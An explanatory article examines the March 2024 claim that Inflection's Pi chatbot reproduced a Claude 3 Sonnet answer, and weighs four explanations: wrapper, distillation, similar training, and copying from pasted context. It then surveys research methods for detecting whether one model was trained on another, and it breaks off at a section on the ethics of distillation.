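# Inflection's Pi and the answers that matched Claude's, March 2024

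## What happened with Pi in March 2024

Pi is a chatbot that Inflection AI, an American start-up, released in May 2023. On 7 March 2024 the company announced a new model for it, Inflection-2.5. The same day a user of X, formerly Twitter, posted an answer from Pi that closely matched one from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Inflection's rival Anthropic had released three days earlier. People asked whether Pi was passing its users' questions to Claude, or whether Inflection had trained its own model on Claude's answers. Inflection replied on 8 March that the user had earlier pasted Claude's answer into Pi.

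A large language model, or model, is a program trained on text that writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A model's context is the text it receives as input when it answers, including any earlier messages that the product supplies. A wrapper is a product that sends its users' questions to another company's model and shows the answers as its own. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. People suspected either that Pi was a wrapper around Claude or that Inflection had distilled Claude. Inflection answered that Claude's words had reached Pi through the context, because the user put them there.

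### Inflection-2.5 and Claude 3

Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection. Suleyman had earlier co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn, and The Decoder describes Simonyan as a former DeepMind researcher. SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI rolls out new large language model to its Pi chatbot* (2024) reported that the company had raised more than $1.5 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and other investors.

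Pi was at first narrower than its competitors. Fortune (2023) reported its makers' argument that they had not designed it "for generality" and that being more constrained might make it a little safer. The magazine wondered whether a deliberately dull chatbot was a good business. Ten months later, Inflection AI wrote in its launch announcement, *Inflection-2.5* (2024), that it was "adding IQ to Pi's exceptional EQ", and listed coding, business plans and revision for a biology exam among the things people now used Pi for. It had also given Pi live web search. People could now use Pi for the same kinds of tasks as Claude and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which made side-by-side comparison an obvious thing for a curious user to try.

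The announcement described Inflection-2.5 as an "in-house" model, which would be false if Pi were a wrapper around Claude. Inflection's main claim was that the model achieved more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance across a range of reasoning and knowledge tasks, with 40% of the computation used to train GPT-4. The company put its first model, Inflection-1, at about 72% of GPT-4's level with about 4% of the training computation. By these figures, Inflection-2.5 used about ten times as much training computation as Inflection-1 and scored about 22 percentage points higher.

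Inflection made these measurements of its own product, and some of the comparisons were loose. It took GPT-4's score on one coding test from a public leaderboard entry dated May 2023, and on another from figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But it also did a useful check of MT-Bench, a widely used test for chatbots. It found that nearly a quarter of the reasoning, mathematics and coding examples had wrong reference answers or flawed questions, and released a corrected version.

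The 40% figure is harder to assess because the announcement gives no source for it. Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote the next day that he hadn't known GPT-4's training computation was public. *AI #55*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter, is also sceptical and points out that a model can "approach" GPT-4's performance in many senses, particularly on benchmarks.

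Inflection's announcement included a qualification that matters more for the dispute than any of the scores. The company wrote that it had tested the model then powering Pi, but that users might have a slightly different experience because of web retrieval, the structure of prompts and "other production-side differences". People who used Pi's website were therefore talking to a model combined with whatever text the product fed into it. There could be a lot of that text. Inflection reported one million daily and six million monthly users, who had exchanged more than four billion messages with Pi. It said the average conversation lasted 33 minutes and one in ten ran for over an hour.

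Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* (2024), which had the figures first, reports that Pi had already been using Inflection-2.5 "in recent weeks" before the announcement, and that by 7 March the new model was serving the majority of users. Willison dates the release of Claude 3 to 4 March. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* (2024) introduces three models: Opus, the most capable; Haiku, the fastest and cheapest; and Sonnet, between them. If Axios had the timing right, at least some version of Inflection-2.5 was answering Pi's users before the public could use Claude 3 Sonnet. Inflection could have updated the model in the meantime, and the announcement does not rule that out.

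### The complaint and Inflection's reply

Little record of the exchange survives, but its timing is well established. X encodes each post's creation time in the post's ID number. Dividing that number by 4,194,304 (2 to the power of 22), dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and that appear under a post once enough raters of differing views find them helpful, have the same kind of ID number, so they can be used to check the method. For the note attached to the complaint about Pi, the calculation gives exactly the millisecond that Birdwatch Archive (2024), a public archive of Community Notes, lists as the note's creation time.

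| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 March, 22:42 | A user of X posts the complaint about Pi |
| 8 March, 18:45 | Inflection replies on X |
| 8 March, 19:12 | A Community Note cites Inflection's reply |
| 8 March, 19:21 | Another Community Note, attached to the complaint, cites the same reply |
| 9 March, 07:23 | The 19:21 note gains the status "currently rated helpful" |

The user posted the complaint more than three hours after SiliconANGLE had updated its report of the launch, so the announcement was already public. Inflection took about twenty hours to respond. Within forty minutes of the reply, two people had written Community Notes based on it.

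According to the 19:21 note, "Context is shared across conversations with Pi", and the user had copied Claude's response into Pi in a different thread. When asked the same question again, according to the note, "Pi simply recited Claude's answer from that thread." According to the 19:12 note, preserved on a second page of Birdwatch Archive (2024), the user had obtained the response "after copy-pasting the output from Claude earlier in the conversation with Pi".

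Both authors linked to the same post by Inflection but described different events. If the user pasted the answer earlier in the same conversation, it would have been in Pi's context, as it would be with nearly any chatbot. If the user pasted it in another conversation, Pi needed memory across conversations, a product feature that adds text from a user's earlier chats to the context of a new one. Inflection's own wording would presumably show which it meant, but only these two paraphrases have turned up. Which paraphrase is right affects how plausible the explanation is.

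Much else about the exchange is missing too. Birdwatch Archive links to the complaint but does not reproduce it, and the link has a placeholder where the account name should be. The archive's operator says X has become too unstable for embedded posts to work reliably. It is not known who wrote the complaint, how it was worded, what the two chatbots were asked, or what they answered. The missing answers are the most serious gap, because without them nobody can measure how close the match was, whether it ran word for word over several paragraphs or consisted of the same points in the same order. No response from the user to Inflection's account has been found, nor any comment from Anthropic. Such posts may still have existed.

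The 19:21 note has the phrase "the same question", so the user had evidently put one question to both systems, and the word "recited" suggests something closer to copying than to a resemblance in style. The form for writing notes lists several reasons for calling a post misleading, including factual error and manipulated media, but the 19:21 note writer ticked only the one for missing important context. As far as the notes show, nobody on Inflection's side thought the user had faked the answer. Both sides accepted that Pi had produced text that came from Claude, but they disagreed about how it got there.

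The note gained "helpful" status almost 33 hours after the complaint, and Birdwatch Archive shows that it still had that status on 10 March. Under the rules of Community Notes, this means people who usually disagree in their ratings agreed that the note was useful. It doesn't show that any of them had checked the user's chat history with Pi, which only the user and Inflection could have done. The only source in either note is Inflection's own post. The notes made the company's explanation more visible and probably settled the question for many readers, but they add no independent evidence that the explanation is true.

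Another allegation is that Pi called itself Claude. A pasted answer could not explain this if it happened in a fresh conversation with none of Claude's text in the context. No dated report of it has turned up, and the allegation carries little weight without a date, a screenshot and the preceding conversation. Models' answers about which model they were or who made them were unreliable that month anyway. In *AI #55*, thezvi shared an inquiry by Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, into why Claude 3 often seemed to identify as GPT-4. Janus's explanation was roughly that Claude's training text included a great deal of GPT-4's writing, which resembled Claude's own, so Claude treated it as its own account of itself.

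### Reaction, and the move to Microsoft

It is difficult to say how widely people discussed the match. The clearest record from the time is one sentence in AI News, a daily newsletter for software engineers, which wrote in its summary of the launch that "the community noted similarities between Inflection 2.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet". The sentence mentions neither the pasted answer nor Inflection's reply, which came a day after the launch.

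That sentence is limited evidence, because AI News was largely the work of language models. For AI News' *Stable Diffusion 3* (2024), two days before the launch, the operators collected posts from 356 accounts on X and 22 servers on Discord, a chat platform, and had models condense them. They printed the results under the models' names, including Claude 3 Sonnet, calling them the "subjective best of 3 runs" and noting that Sonnet had misunderstood the task on one attempt. If they put together the later issue in the same way, its sentence is decent evidence that somebody in the sample had remarked on a resemblance. It doesn't show how many people did, or whether they meant the single answer on X or a likeness in general style.

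Other writers were more interested in what the launch meant for competition. In his 8 March entry, Willison wrote that if the benchmark claims held up, Inflection-2.5 was one of four models, including Claude 3 Opus, to have joined GPT-4's class within about a month.

Inflection did not compete for long. On 19 March, twelve days after the launch, Microsoft named Suleyman head of its consumer AI business and hired most of Inflection's staff (Bass, 2024, *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind’s co-founder*). Simonyan joined him as chief scientist of the new group (SiliconANGLE, 2024, *Microsoft appoints Inflection AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*). Inflection remained a separate company, an unusual arrangement that Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, called the most important "non-acquisition" in AI.

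No evidence has turned up that the quarrel over Pi led to the departure, though the two came within a fortnight of each other. Microsoft had ties to Inflection well before March. It was an investor, and its Azure cloud service was one of the two computing suppliers that Inflection thanked at the end of its launch announcement. Inflection carried on under a new chief executive, with a revised business model.

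## Four explanations for a near-identical answer

The accusation against Inflection amounts to a short argument:

1. Pi's answer matched Claude's almost word for word.
2. Models that different companies build independently do not produce such matches.
3. So either Pi runs on Claude or Inflection trained its model on Claude's answers.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the two answers did match and independent models never match like this, because somebody could have put Claude's words into Pi's context. The argument also needs the premise that Pi's context contained no text from Claude, and Inflection denied that premise.

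Nobody can check the first premise without the missing answers. The second, about whether independent models produce "such matches", depends on the kind of match. Independent models almost never write the same long passage word for word, but they often make the same points in similar language.

That leaves four explanations. Pi may have been a wrapper around Claude. Inflection may have distilled Claude. The two companies may have trained their models on similar text and towards a similar style, so that the models answered alike without any direct connection. Or Pi may have copied an answer that the user had pasted in.

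### What an exact match would show

Each token a model chooses depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose Claude has written an answer of 100 tokens and a second model gets the same question. To reproduce the answer, the second model must choose the same token as Claude 100 times in a row. If the probability of matching each token is *p*, given that all the earlier tokens matched, the probability of a complete match is *p*¹⁰⁰.

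| Chance of choosing the same next token | Chance of matching all 100 tokens | Average number of tokens before the first difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 2 in 10 billion | 4 |
| 0.95 | about 0.6% | 19 |
| 0.99 | about 37% | 99 |

These probabilities are illustrative, not measurements of Pi or Claude. In real text the probability varies by token. It is close to 1 in the middle of a set phrase and much lower at the start of a sentence, where many openings would work. A standard definition is therefore much easier to match by chance than personal advice. Once the second model produces a different word, it is also continuing a different text, so the two answers tend to drift further apart.

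Distillation raises *p*, because a student trained on Claude's answers chooses Claude's words more often. But even if it raised *p* from 0.8 to 0.95, only about one 100-token answer in 170 would match completely. A student can memorise an answer, but usually only if that answer was in its training data, probably many times. The user's answer from Claude was newly generated, and was one of many Claude could have given. A match running over several paragraphs would be surprising even if Inflection had distilled Claude, and more surprising if the two models had only had similar training.

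A wrapper explains a close match much better, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a perfect one. Chatbots usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so the same model can word its answer differently each time. Suppose a 100-token answer has 20 places where Claude chooses one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rest never varies. Two runs would agree at any one of these places with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, and at all 20 only about 2% of the time. Inflection would presumably also have instructed Claude to write in Pi's chatty style, which would have changed the wording further.

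Copying doesn't have this difficulty, because the answer Claude gave the user is already in the context. A long, exact match therefore favours copying most, then a wrapper, and distillation much less. A loose match, with the same points in the same order and a few shared phrases, would fit all four explanations.

### How alike different models' answers are

Loose matches between models are common. The largest study of them is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected some 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They chose 100 of these, had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, and gave detailed results for 25 of the models. To compare two answers, they turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and measured how closely the two embeddings pointed in the same direction, with a score of 1 meaning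 the same direction.

The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Answers from a single model were also repetitive. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. These scores are not percentages of shared words, and two answers can score 0.8 without having a sentence in common.

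Jiang and colleagues also found shared wording. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Because both are Qwen models, they are poor evidence about models from unrelated companies. The study did not establish why models converge, but it mentions shared data sources and contamination (the unplanned presence of other models' outputs in training text) as possible causes.

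*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. The original study's only point of comparison was pairs of answers to different questions, which score about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to one question will score higher, since they share a topic and a vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

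Some convergence remains after this correction. The original study's same-question pairs passed 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Of 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% involved a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how varied human answers to these requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid volunteers but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected most submissions came from language models. They also point out that identical short answers can be coincidences, since people finishing the phrase "as busy as a" will often choose the same word.

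Similar training is therefore a good explanation for Pi's answers sharing ideas, structure or stock phrases with Claude's, but a poor one for identical paragraphs. The shared phrases that Jiang and colleagues quote from different companies' models are three to five words long, and neither study measured how often such models write the same paragraph. The models quoted also date from late 2024 and early 2025. By then the web held more machine-written text than when Inflection trained its model, so unrelated models may have been less alike in March 2024.

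### How a pasted answer comes back

Suppose someone asks Claude how to prepare for a difficult conversation, then pastes the answer into Pi to see how Pi responds. The answer could return later in four steps:

1. Inflection's servers store the pasted text as part of the user's chat history.
2. The user opens a new conversation, and Pi's memory adds text from the earlier one to the context.
3. The user asks Pi the question that Claude had answered.
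4. The model, which now has both the question and a finished answer in its context, writes that answer out again.

The last step is ordinary behaviour for a language model. Training text contains many repeated passages, such as quotations and refrains, and models learn to continue them. Once a model starts repeating a passage from its context, the probability of each following token can be very close to 1. At 0.999 per token, the chance of reproducing 100 tokens without an error is about 90%.

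The second step is the doubtful one because it depends on how Pi's memory worked. If Pi had kept only a summary, such as a note that the user had asked about difficult conversations, Claude's wording would have been lost. Inflection's explanation holds only if all or most of the original text reached the new context.

Reports from Pi's launch make this plausible. Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, reported in Fortune that Pi remembered at least 100 turns of dialogue, even after a user had logged out and back in. ChatGPT at that time forgot everything between chats. Konrad's Forbes article from the same week, *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*, also gives the figure of 100 turns and adds that the memory carried over between the website, the iPhone app and messaging services such as WhatsApp. SiliconANGLE (2023) described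 a demonstration in which Pi asked Mustafa Suleyman how "that pond project" had gone the previous weekend.

A memory of 100 turns would easily cover an afternoon spent comparing two chatbots. But those reports were ten months old by March 2024, and they describe a history that carried over across a user's devices, without explaining what happened when a user kept several threads. Inflection AI's *Pi*, an App Store listing with a 2024 copyright date, offers "multiple conversations at once" without mentioning whether they share memory.

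Inflection AI's *Why does Pi seem to forget earlier messages?*, a help page online in June 2026, suggests instead that each chat has a separate memory. It explains that Pi may summarise older messages when a chat gets long, and advises people who want to resume a discussion to reopen the old chat. The company had changed a great deal by then, so the page is weak evidence about how Pi worked in March 2024. No documentation found from that month describes how threads shared memory. The statement that they did comes from the Community Note on Birdwatch Archive that places the pasted text in another thread.

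If the other note on Birdwatch Archive is right that the text was in the same conversation, Inflection's explanation doesn't depend on this feature. But the user could then have scrolled up and seen Claude's answer, so posting the result as evidence against Inflection would have been careless or dishonest. A screenshot of the whole conversation would have settled the matter.

If the text was in another thread, the user could easily have made an honest mistake. The text would not have been visible in the new thread, and few people expected chatbots to carry text between chats. Fortune (2024) reported in mid-February that OpenAI was only then testing such a memory for ChatGPT, with a small share of its users. But Inflection's explanation would then depend on Pi having a similar memory, which nobody outside the company is known to have confirmed.

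Pi had recently gained live web search, so it could also in principle have found Claude's answer on a public page and repeated it without the user supplying it. Someone would have had to publish that same answer within three days of the model's release, and neither note mentions a search.

### What the dates rule out

Axios reported that Pi was already using Inflection-2.5 before Claude 3 came out on 4 March. To distil Claude 3 Sonnet, Inflection would have had to collect Sonnet's answers, train on them, test the result and deploy it. It could not have done this for a model that was already running in February unless it had early access to Sonnet, and there is no sign that it did.

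The argument is good against one version of the accusation, that Inflection built Inflection-2.5 out of Claude 3 Sonnet's answers, but it relies on Axios's report of what Inflection said about its own launch. It also doesn't rule out other versions. The company could have updated the model after 4 March, since further training on a few thousand answers can take days or less. It could also have trained on answers from older Claude models, which had been available since 2023. Pi might then have picked up habits that Claude 3 Sonnet shared with its predecessors, although this would produce similar answers rather than a copied passage. Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, complained that none of the makers of that month's leading models was open about its training data, so there is no published record to check.

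The dates are consistent with Pi being a wrapper, because a company that forwards questions to another company's model can switch to a newer one as soon as it is on sale. But many people would have noticed a wrapper. Pi had a million daily users, and if Inflection had been sending their questions to Claude, anyone with access to both products could have repeatedly found close matches. Only one such match is on record. Inflection could have forwarded just some of the questions, which would have been harder to spot, but there is no evidence that it did.

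### The check that could have settled it

Anyone with the original question could have tested Inflection's explanation in March 2024 by opening several new Pi accounts, pasting nothing into them, and asking the question in the same words, perhaps 20 times in all. Asking Claude 3 Sonnet and an unrelated model such as GPT-4 the same question 20 times each would have shown how much the answers varied and how much resemblance was normal. The four explanations predict different results.

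| Explanation | What Pi would write in a new account |
|---|---|
| Wrapper | Answers about as close to Claude's as Claude's own repeated answers are to one another, apart from changes of style |
| Distillation | Answers with Claude's habits and favourite phrases, but seldom the same sentences |
| Similar training | Answers with familiar ideas and stock phrases, about as close to GPT-4's as to Claude's |
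| Copying from the context | No unusual resemblance until someone pastes in Claude's answer |

The check needs repeating because chatbots choose words with some randomness, so one different answer would prove little. If Pi failed to reproduce Claude's answer in 20 independent attempts, the tester could be 95% confident that Pi reproduced it less than about 14% of the time. A near-verbatim match from a clean account would have been very hard for Inflection to explain. The check would have been less useful for telling distillation from similar training, since both would produce loose resemblances.

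A second test could have examined Pi's memory directly. The tester would paste a passage containing an invented detail, such as advice from a psychologist who doesn't exist, into one thread and then ask a related question in another. If Pi mentioned the psychologist in its answer, text must have passed between the threads.

No record has turned up of anyone running either test at the time. Running them now would show only how Pi behaves with its current model and memory, and the original question is missing.

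## How to tell whether one model was trained on another

If Inflection had trained Inflection-2.5 on Claude's answers, the evidence would be in the model's general habits, because a model trained this way seldom reproduces one of the other model's answers in full. Researchers have developed several ways to look for such habits, but people on social media have mostly used the cruder method of asking the chatbot its name.

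### How distillation works

To distil a chatbot, a developer sends it many prompts, stores the answers and trains a student on them. For each token of a stored answer, the student computes how probable that token is, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. Training then adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the teacher's tokens more probable. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

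loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

The sum is over every token in the stored answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives this formula and focuses on this method, supervised fine-tuning, because developers use it widely.

Suppose the teacher's answer is "Take a slow breath", with one token per word, and the student gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61 + 0.22, or about 2.6. "Slow" accounts for more than half of it, because the student would probably have produced another word there. Over thousands of answers, the student learns the adjectives the teacher uses most, along with its facts. The formula applies equally to a correct date, a polite opening and the sentence "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic", if the stored answers contain them.

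A developer with fuller access can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities instead of its chosen words. The teacher might have given "slow" a probability of 60% and "deep" 30%, which a single written answer doesn't reveal. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes matching probabilities across the whole vocabulary as common practice and tests a version that stores only 15 values for each position, about 0.01% of the vocabulary. Even those 15 values must come from inside the teacher, and a public chatbot returns only text. A rival company can still approximate the probabilities from text, because over many answers "slow" and "deep" turn up in roughly the teacher's proportions, and a student that minimises its training loss learns those proportions.

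Contamination changes a model through the same training loss as distillation. Models learn mostly by predicting the next token of web pages and other documents, so when a page contains an answer from ChatGPT, the model learns to write like ChatGPT. Such answers are usually a small part of the training text, whereas in distillation they may be all of it. But the finished model contains no record of whether its developer collected them on purpose.

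### Chatbots that give the wrong name

Distillation and contamination can both put "I am Claude" into a model's training text. The name can also come from the context, if the user mentioned it or the product included it in a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's first message). Or the model may be guessing. It can't look up who built it, so unless the developer trains in a name or supplies one, it will tend to use the name its training text most often gives to an AI assistant. A commenter under *Some models don't identify with their official name*, an undated online survey, reports that some models trained on text from before 2022 and given no name claim to be Siri or Alexa, which distillation is very unlikely to explain.

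An early dispute concerned Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Hindu reported that in December 2023 a user of X posted a screenshot in which Grok declined a request by citing "OpenAI's use case policy". Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok, replied that the web was "full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had picked some up by accident. In the full statement, which Daily Dot printed, he added that the problem was very rare and that xAI had used no OpenAI code. Accidental contamination is plausible, because people had been posting ChatGPT's refusals online for a year. But not using OpenAI's code doesn't rule out distillation, which requires only the other model's answers.

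DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for V3, a model released in December 2024 that sometimes called itself ChatGPT. The headline of TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* called such a statement "all the proof I need". According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on a later model, V3's base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but the company hadn't added any intentionally. This explanation covers the base model, which is the product of the first and largest stage of training, but not the later stage in which DeepSeek trained V3 to act as an assistant. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company's researchers also told referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

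The case of MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, is harder to interpret. *MiniMax M2.5 is trained by Claude Opus 4.6?*, a 2026 post by Orellius on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reported that the model kept repeating "I'm Claude, an AI assistant created by Anthropic". Distillation is a real possibility, since Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses MiniMax and two other companies of it. But Orellius was using OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* left MiniMax's models out of its survey because every available provider on OpenRouter added a hidden system prompt to them. Nobody has shown whether one of those prompts mentioned Claude. One commenter on the forum objected that developers distil answers to useful questions, and that "Who are you?" isn't one. No explanation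 from MiniMax has turned up.

Anthropic's model has made the same kind of mistake. When the survey's author asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Chinese for its name and developer, it answered ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In English, it gave its proper name. Giving a rival's name does not prove that a model was distilled from that rival. A likelier explanation here is that Chinese web pages contain many conversations with those two assistants and that Anthropic trained Claude's identity less thoroughly in Chinese. Anthropic does not appear to have explained the answers.

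Many models sometimes misidentify themselves. The survey used Claude to send 56 requests to each of 102 models, with no system prompt, and either 36 or 38 of them (the post gives both figures) identified themselves as another model at least once. DeepSeek V3 did so 16% of the time. If one in three undistilled models gives a wrong name at some point, and every distilled model does, then a wrong name triples the odds of distillation, raising a 10% probability to 25%. The true rates are unknown, partly because some of the 102 models may well have been distilled. In early 2024 the web presumably held far more text from ChatGPT than from Claude, so "I am Claude" would have been harder to explain by contamination from web text than "I am ChatGPT". A confirmed report of Pi calling itself Claude would therefore be some evidence that it was trained on Claude's output.

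Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of the problem, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, used another language model to classify the answers, and stopped questioning a model after its first mistake. Seven models made a mistake, and 63% of the errors involved naming the wrong creator. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek that had earlier named OpenAI as its developer, gave its own name every time in the study. Developers can evidently correct a wrong name once people complain, so a correct name is no evidence that a model is original.

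Li and colleagues concluded that the models' confusion about their identity came from hallucination (producing false statements) rather than copying. They had compared how often each part of speech appeared in the answers of the confused models and of the models they named, and found large differences. This is good evidence that the confused models weren't wrappers, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a student is a different model from its teacher and may have learned only some subjects from it. The measure was also unstable. DeepSeek and Yi-34B, from different companies, looked similar on one set of questions but could differ considerably on another. Li and colleagues assumed from the start that developers were acting in good faith, but 30% of the 208 people surveyed for the study thought that a model with the wrong identity might have plagiarised another.

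### Recognising a model by its style

A model's writing is better evidence than its name because the writing is harder to correct. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots the same prompts, collected 11,000 answers from each, and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each. The classifier identified the right chatbot for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Between Claude and ChatGPT alone, accuracy was 99.3%.

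Much of the signal was in the choice of words. The classifier's accuracy was still 88.9% when the researchers shuffled the words of every answer, and 91.4% when another model had paraphrased the answers. It fell to 58.1% on summaries of the answers. Jiang and colleagues measured strong similarity between models, which is compatible with these results because two answers can mean nearly the same thing and still differ in how often they use "such as" or "according to".

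Sun and colleagues also showed that a model trained on another model's answers picks up these habits. They trained two copies of one base model, one on answers from Meta's Llama and the other on answers from Google's Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead trained two different base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

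A model's resemblance to another is not enough to identify the model it was trained on. The researchers tried something close to this inference by leaving one chatbot out of the classifier's training and then classifying its answers. With Grok left out, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. This does little to support the suspicions of 2023, because the classifier also assigned most of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT when each was left out. A classifier of this kind must choose one of the names it has, even when none is right. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises other methods for the same winner-takes-all approach.

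### Testing for a particular teacher

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained students from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on answers from five larger models, then tried to work out which of the five had taught each student. Measuring how similar the student's text was to each candidate's gave results close to chance. A simple classifier trained on grammar patterns worked better. It used the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, and identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

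This is much worse than the 98.9% that Sun and colleagues achieved, but the task was harder. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on the students' own answers, and it only had to tell two students apart. Wadhwa and colleagues had to identify a teacher from its students' output, as anyone alleging distillation must do. Their method also assumes that the true teacher is among the candidates.

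Other tests check whether one model was made by modifying another. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave two models the same short, open-ended prompts and checked whether they produced the same first token significantly more often than unrelated control models did. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it found 80–90% of the related pairs. But the related models had been made by adapting another model's parameters, so these error rates don't apply to a student trained from scratch on a teacher's answers. *Stemma* (2026) also tests for shared ancestry and counts a disguised copy of the same model as related, so it would suit the question of whether Pi was a wrapper. It needs token probabilities from the original model but only text from the suspect.

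The most direct test for distillation comes from Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*. They trained 50 comparison models on a teacher's written reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions. They measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning, token by token, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. On a single question, a randomly chosen distilled model outscored a randomly chosen model from the other group only about 67% of the time, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. If 500 questions gave independent evidence, adding up their scores would multiply the gap by the square root of 500, to about 14 standard deviations. Real questions aren't fully independent, but in the experiment the combined scores separated the groups completely. The test caught every distilled suspect at a false-positive rate of about 2%, the lowest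 rate that can be established with 50 comparison models.

These models were small, and Chen and Du assumed that the teacher's owner had logs of the exact questions the suspect's developer had asked. Their independent models had also never been trained on the teacher's writing, so the experiment doesn't show how the test would classify a model trained on the teacher's answers from the web.

A teacher's owner can prepare for such disputes by watermarking its answers. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of watermark in which a secret key steers the model's random choices between words without changing their overall probabilities. A student trained on enough of these answers inherits a faint trace of the key. To find it, the researchers compared the suspected student's text with text that the teacher had produced under the real key and under many decoy keys.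 By luck alone, the real key would match better than 999 decoys only one time in 1,000. At that false-positive rate, the test detected 79% of students with the easiest watermark setting and 45% with the hardest, while the best earlier test detected 29% and 1.3%. Further training on ordinary text can weaken the signal. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) also marks the teacher's answers in advance and sets a limit on false positives.

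### What outsiders could have tried on Pi

All of these tests appeared after March 2024, though the simpler ones would have been possible then. Outsiders could type messages to Pi and read its replies. They couldn't see its token probabilities or make it continue a half-finished answer by Claude as though Pi had written the first half.

| Test | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the teacher | Possible for outsiders with Pi? |
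|---|---|---|---|
| Style classifier (Sun and colleagues) | A few hundred answers | Thousands of answers, and as many from other models | Yes, but it shows only resemblance |
| Grammar patterns (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Up to 200 answers | Answers from every candidate | Yes, with frequent errors |
| First tokens (Nikolić and colleagues) | First tokens after many prompts | The same, and from control models | Roughly, and for a wrapper only |
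| *Stemma* | Text | Token probabilities | No |
| Comparison models (Chen and Du) | Token probabilities, or continuations of the teacher's text | Its answers to the suspect's developer | No |
| Watermark (Chang and colleagues) | Text | Text under the secret key and decoys | No |

The watermark test would have failed even with Anthropic's help. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has built watermarks into the Claude models it has released since August 2026 and is now adding them to older models. Any Claude answers Inflection could have collected for Inflection-2.5 date from more than two years before that date.

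The style classifier was the best option. A tester could have trained it on automatically collected answers from Claude, GPT-4 and several other models, then typed a few hundred of the same prompts into Pi. With 300 answers, the share assigned to Claude would have had a margin of error of about six percentage points. The tester would have had to instruct all the models used for training to write in Pi's chatty style, because otherwise the classifier might have matched Pi with the chattiest of them. The tester would also have had to leave out each model except Claude in turn, to see how often the classifier assigned Claude the answers of a model with no known connection to it. If it had assigned Pi's answers to Claude clearly more often than those models' answers, that would have suggested that Pi was trained on Claude's answers, but not whether Inflection had collected them itself or taken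 them in with its web pages.

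## The dispute over training on other companies' models

Even if a test had shown that Inflection collected Claude's answers and trained its model on them, people would still have disagreed about whether the company had done anything wrong. Critics of distilling a model without its owner's permission make three separate objections: it breaks a contract, it takes the benefit of another company's investment, and it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Only the contract objection depends on how the developer obtained the answers.

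### Breaking a contract

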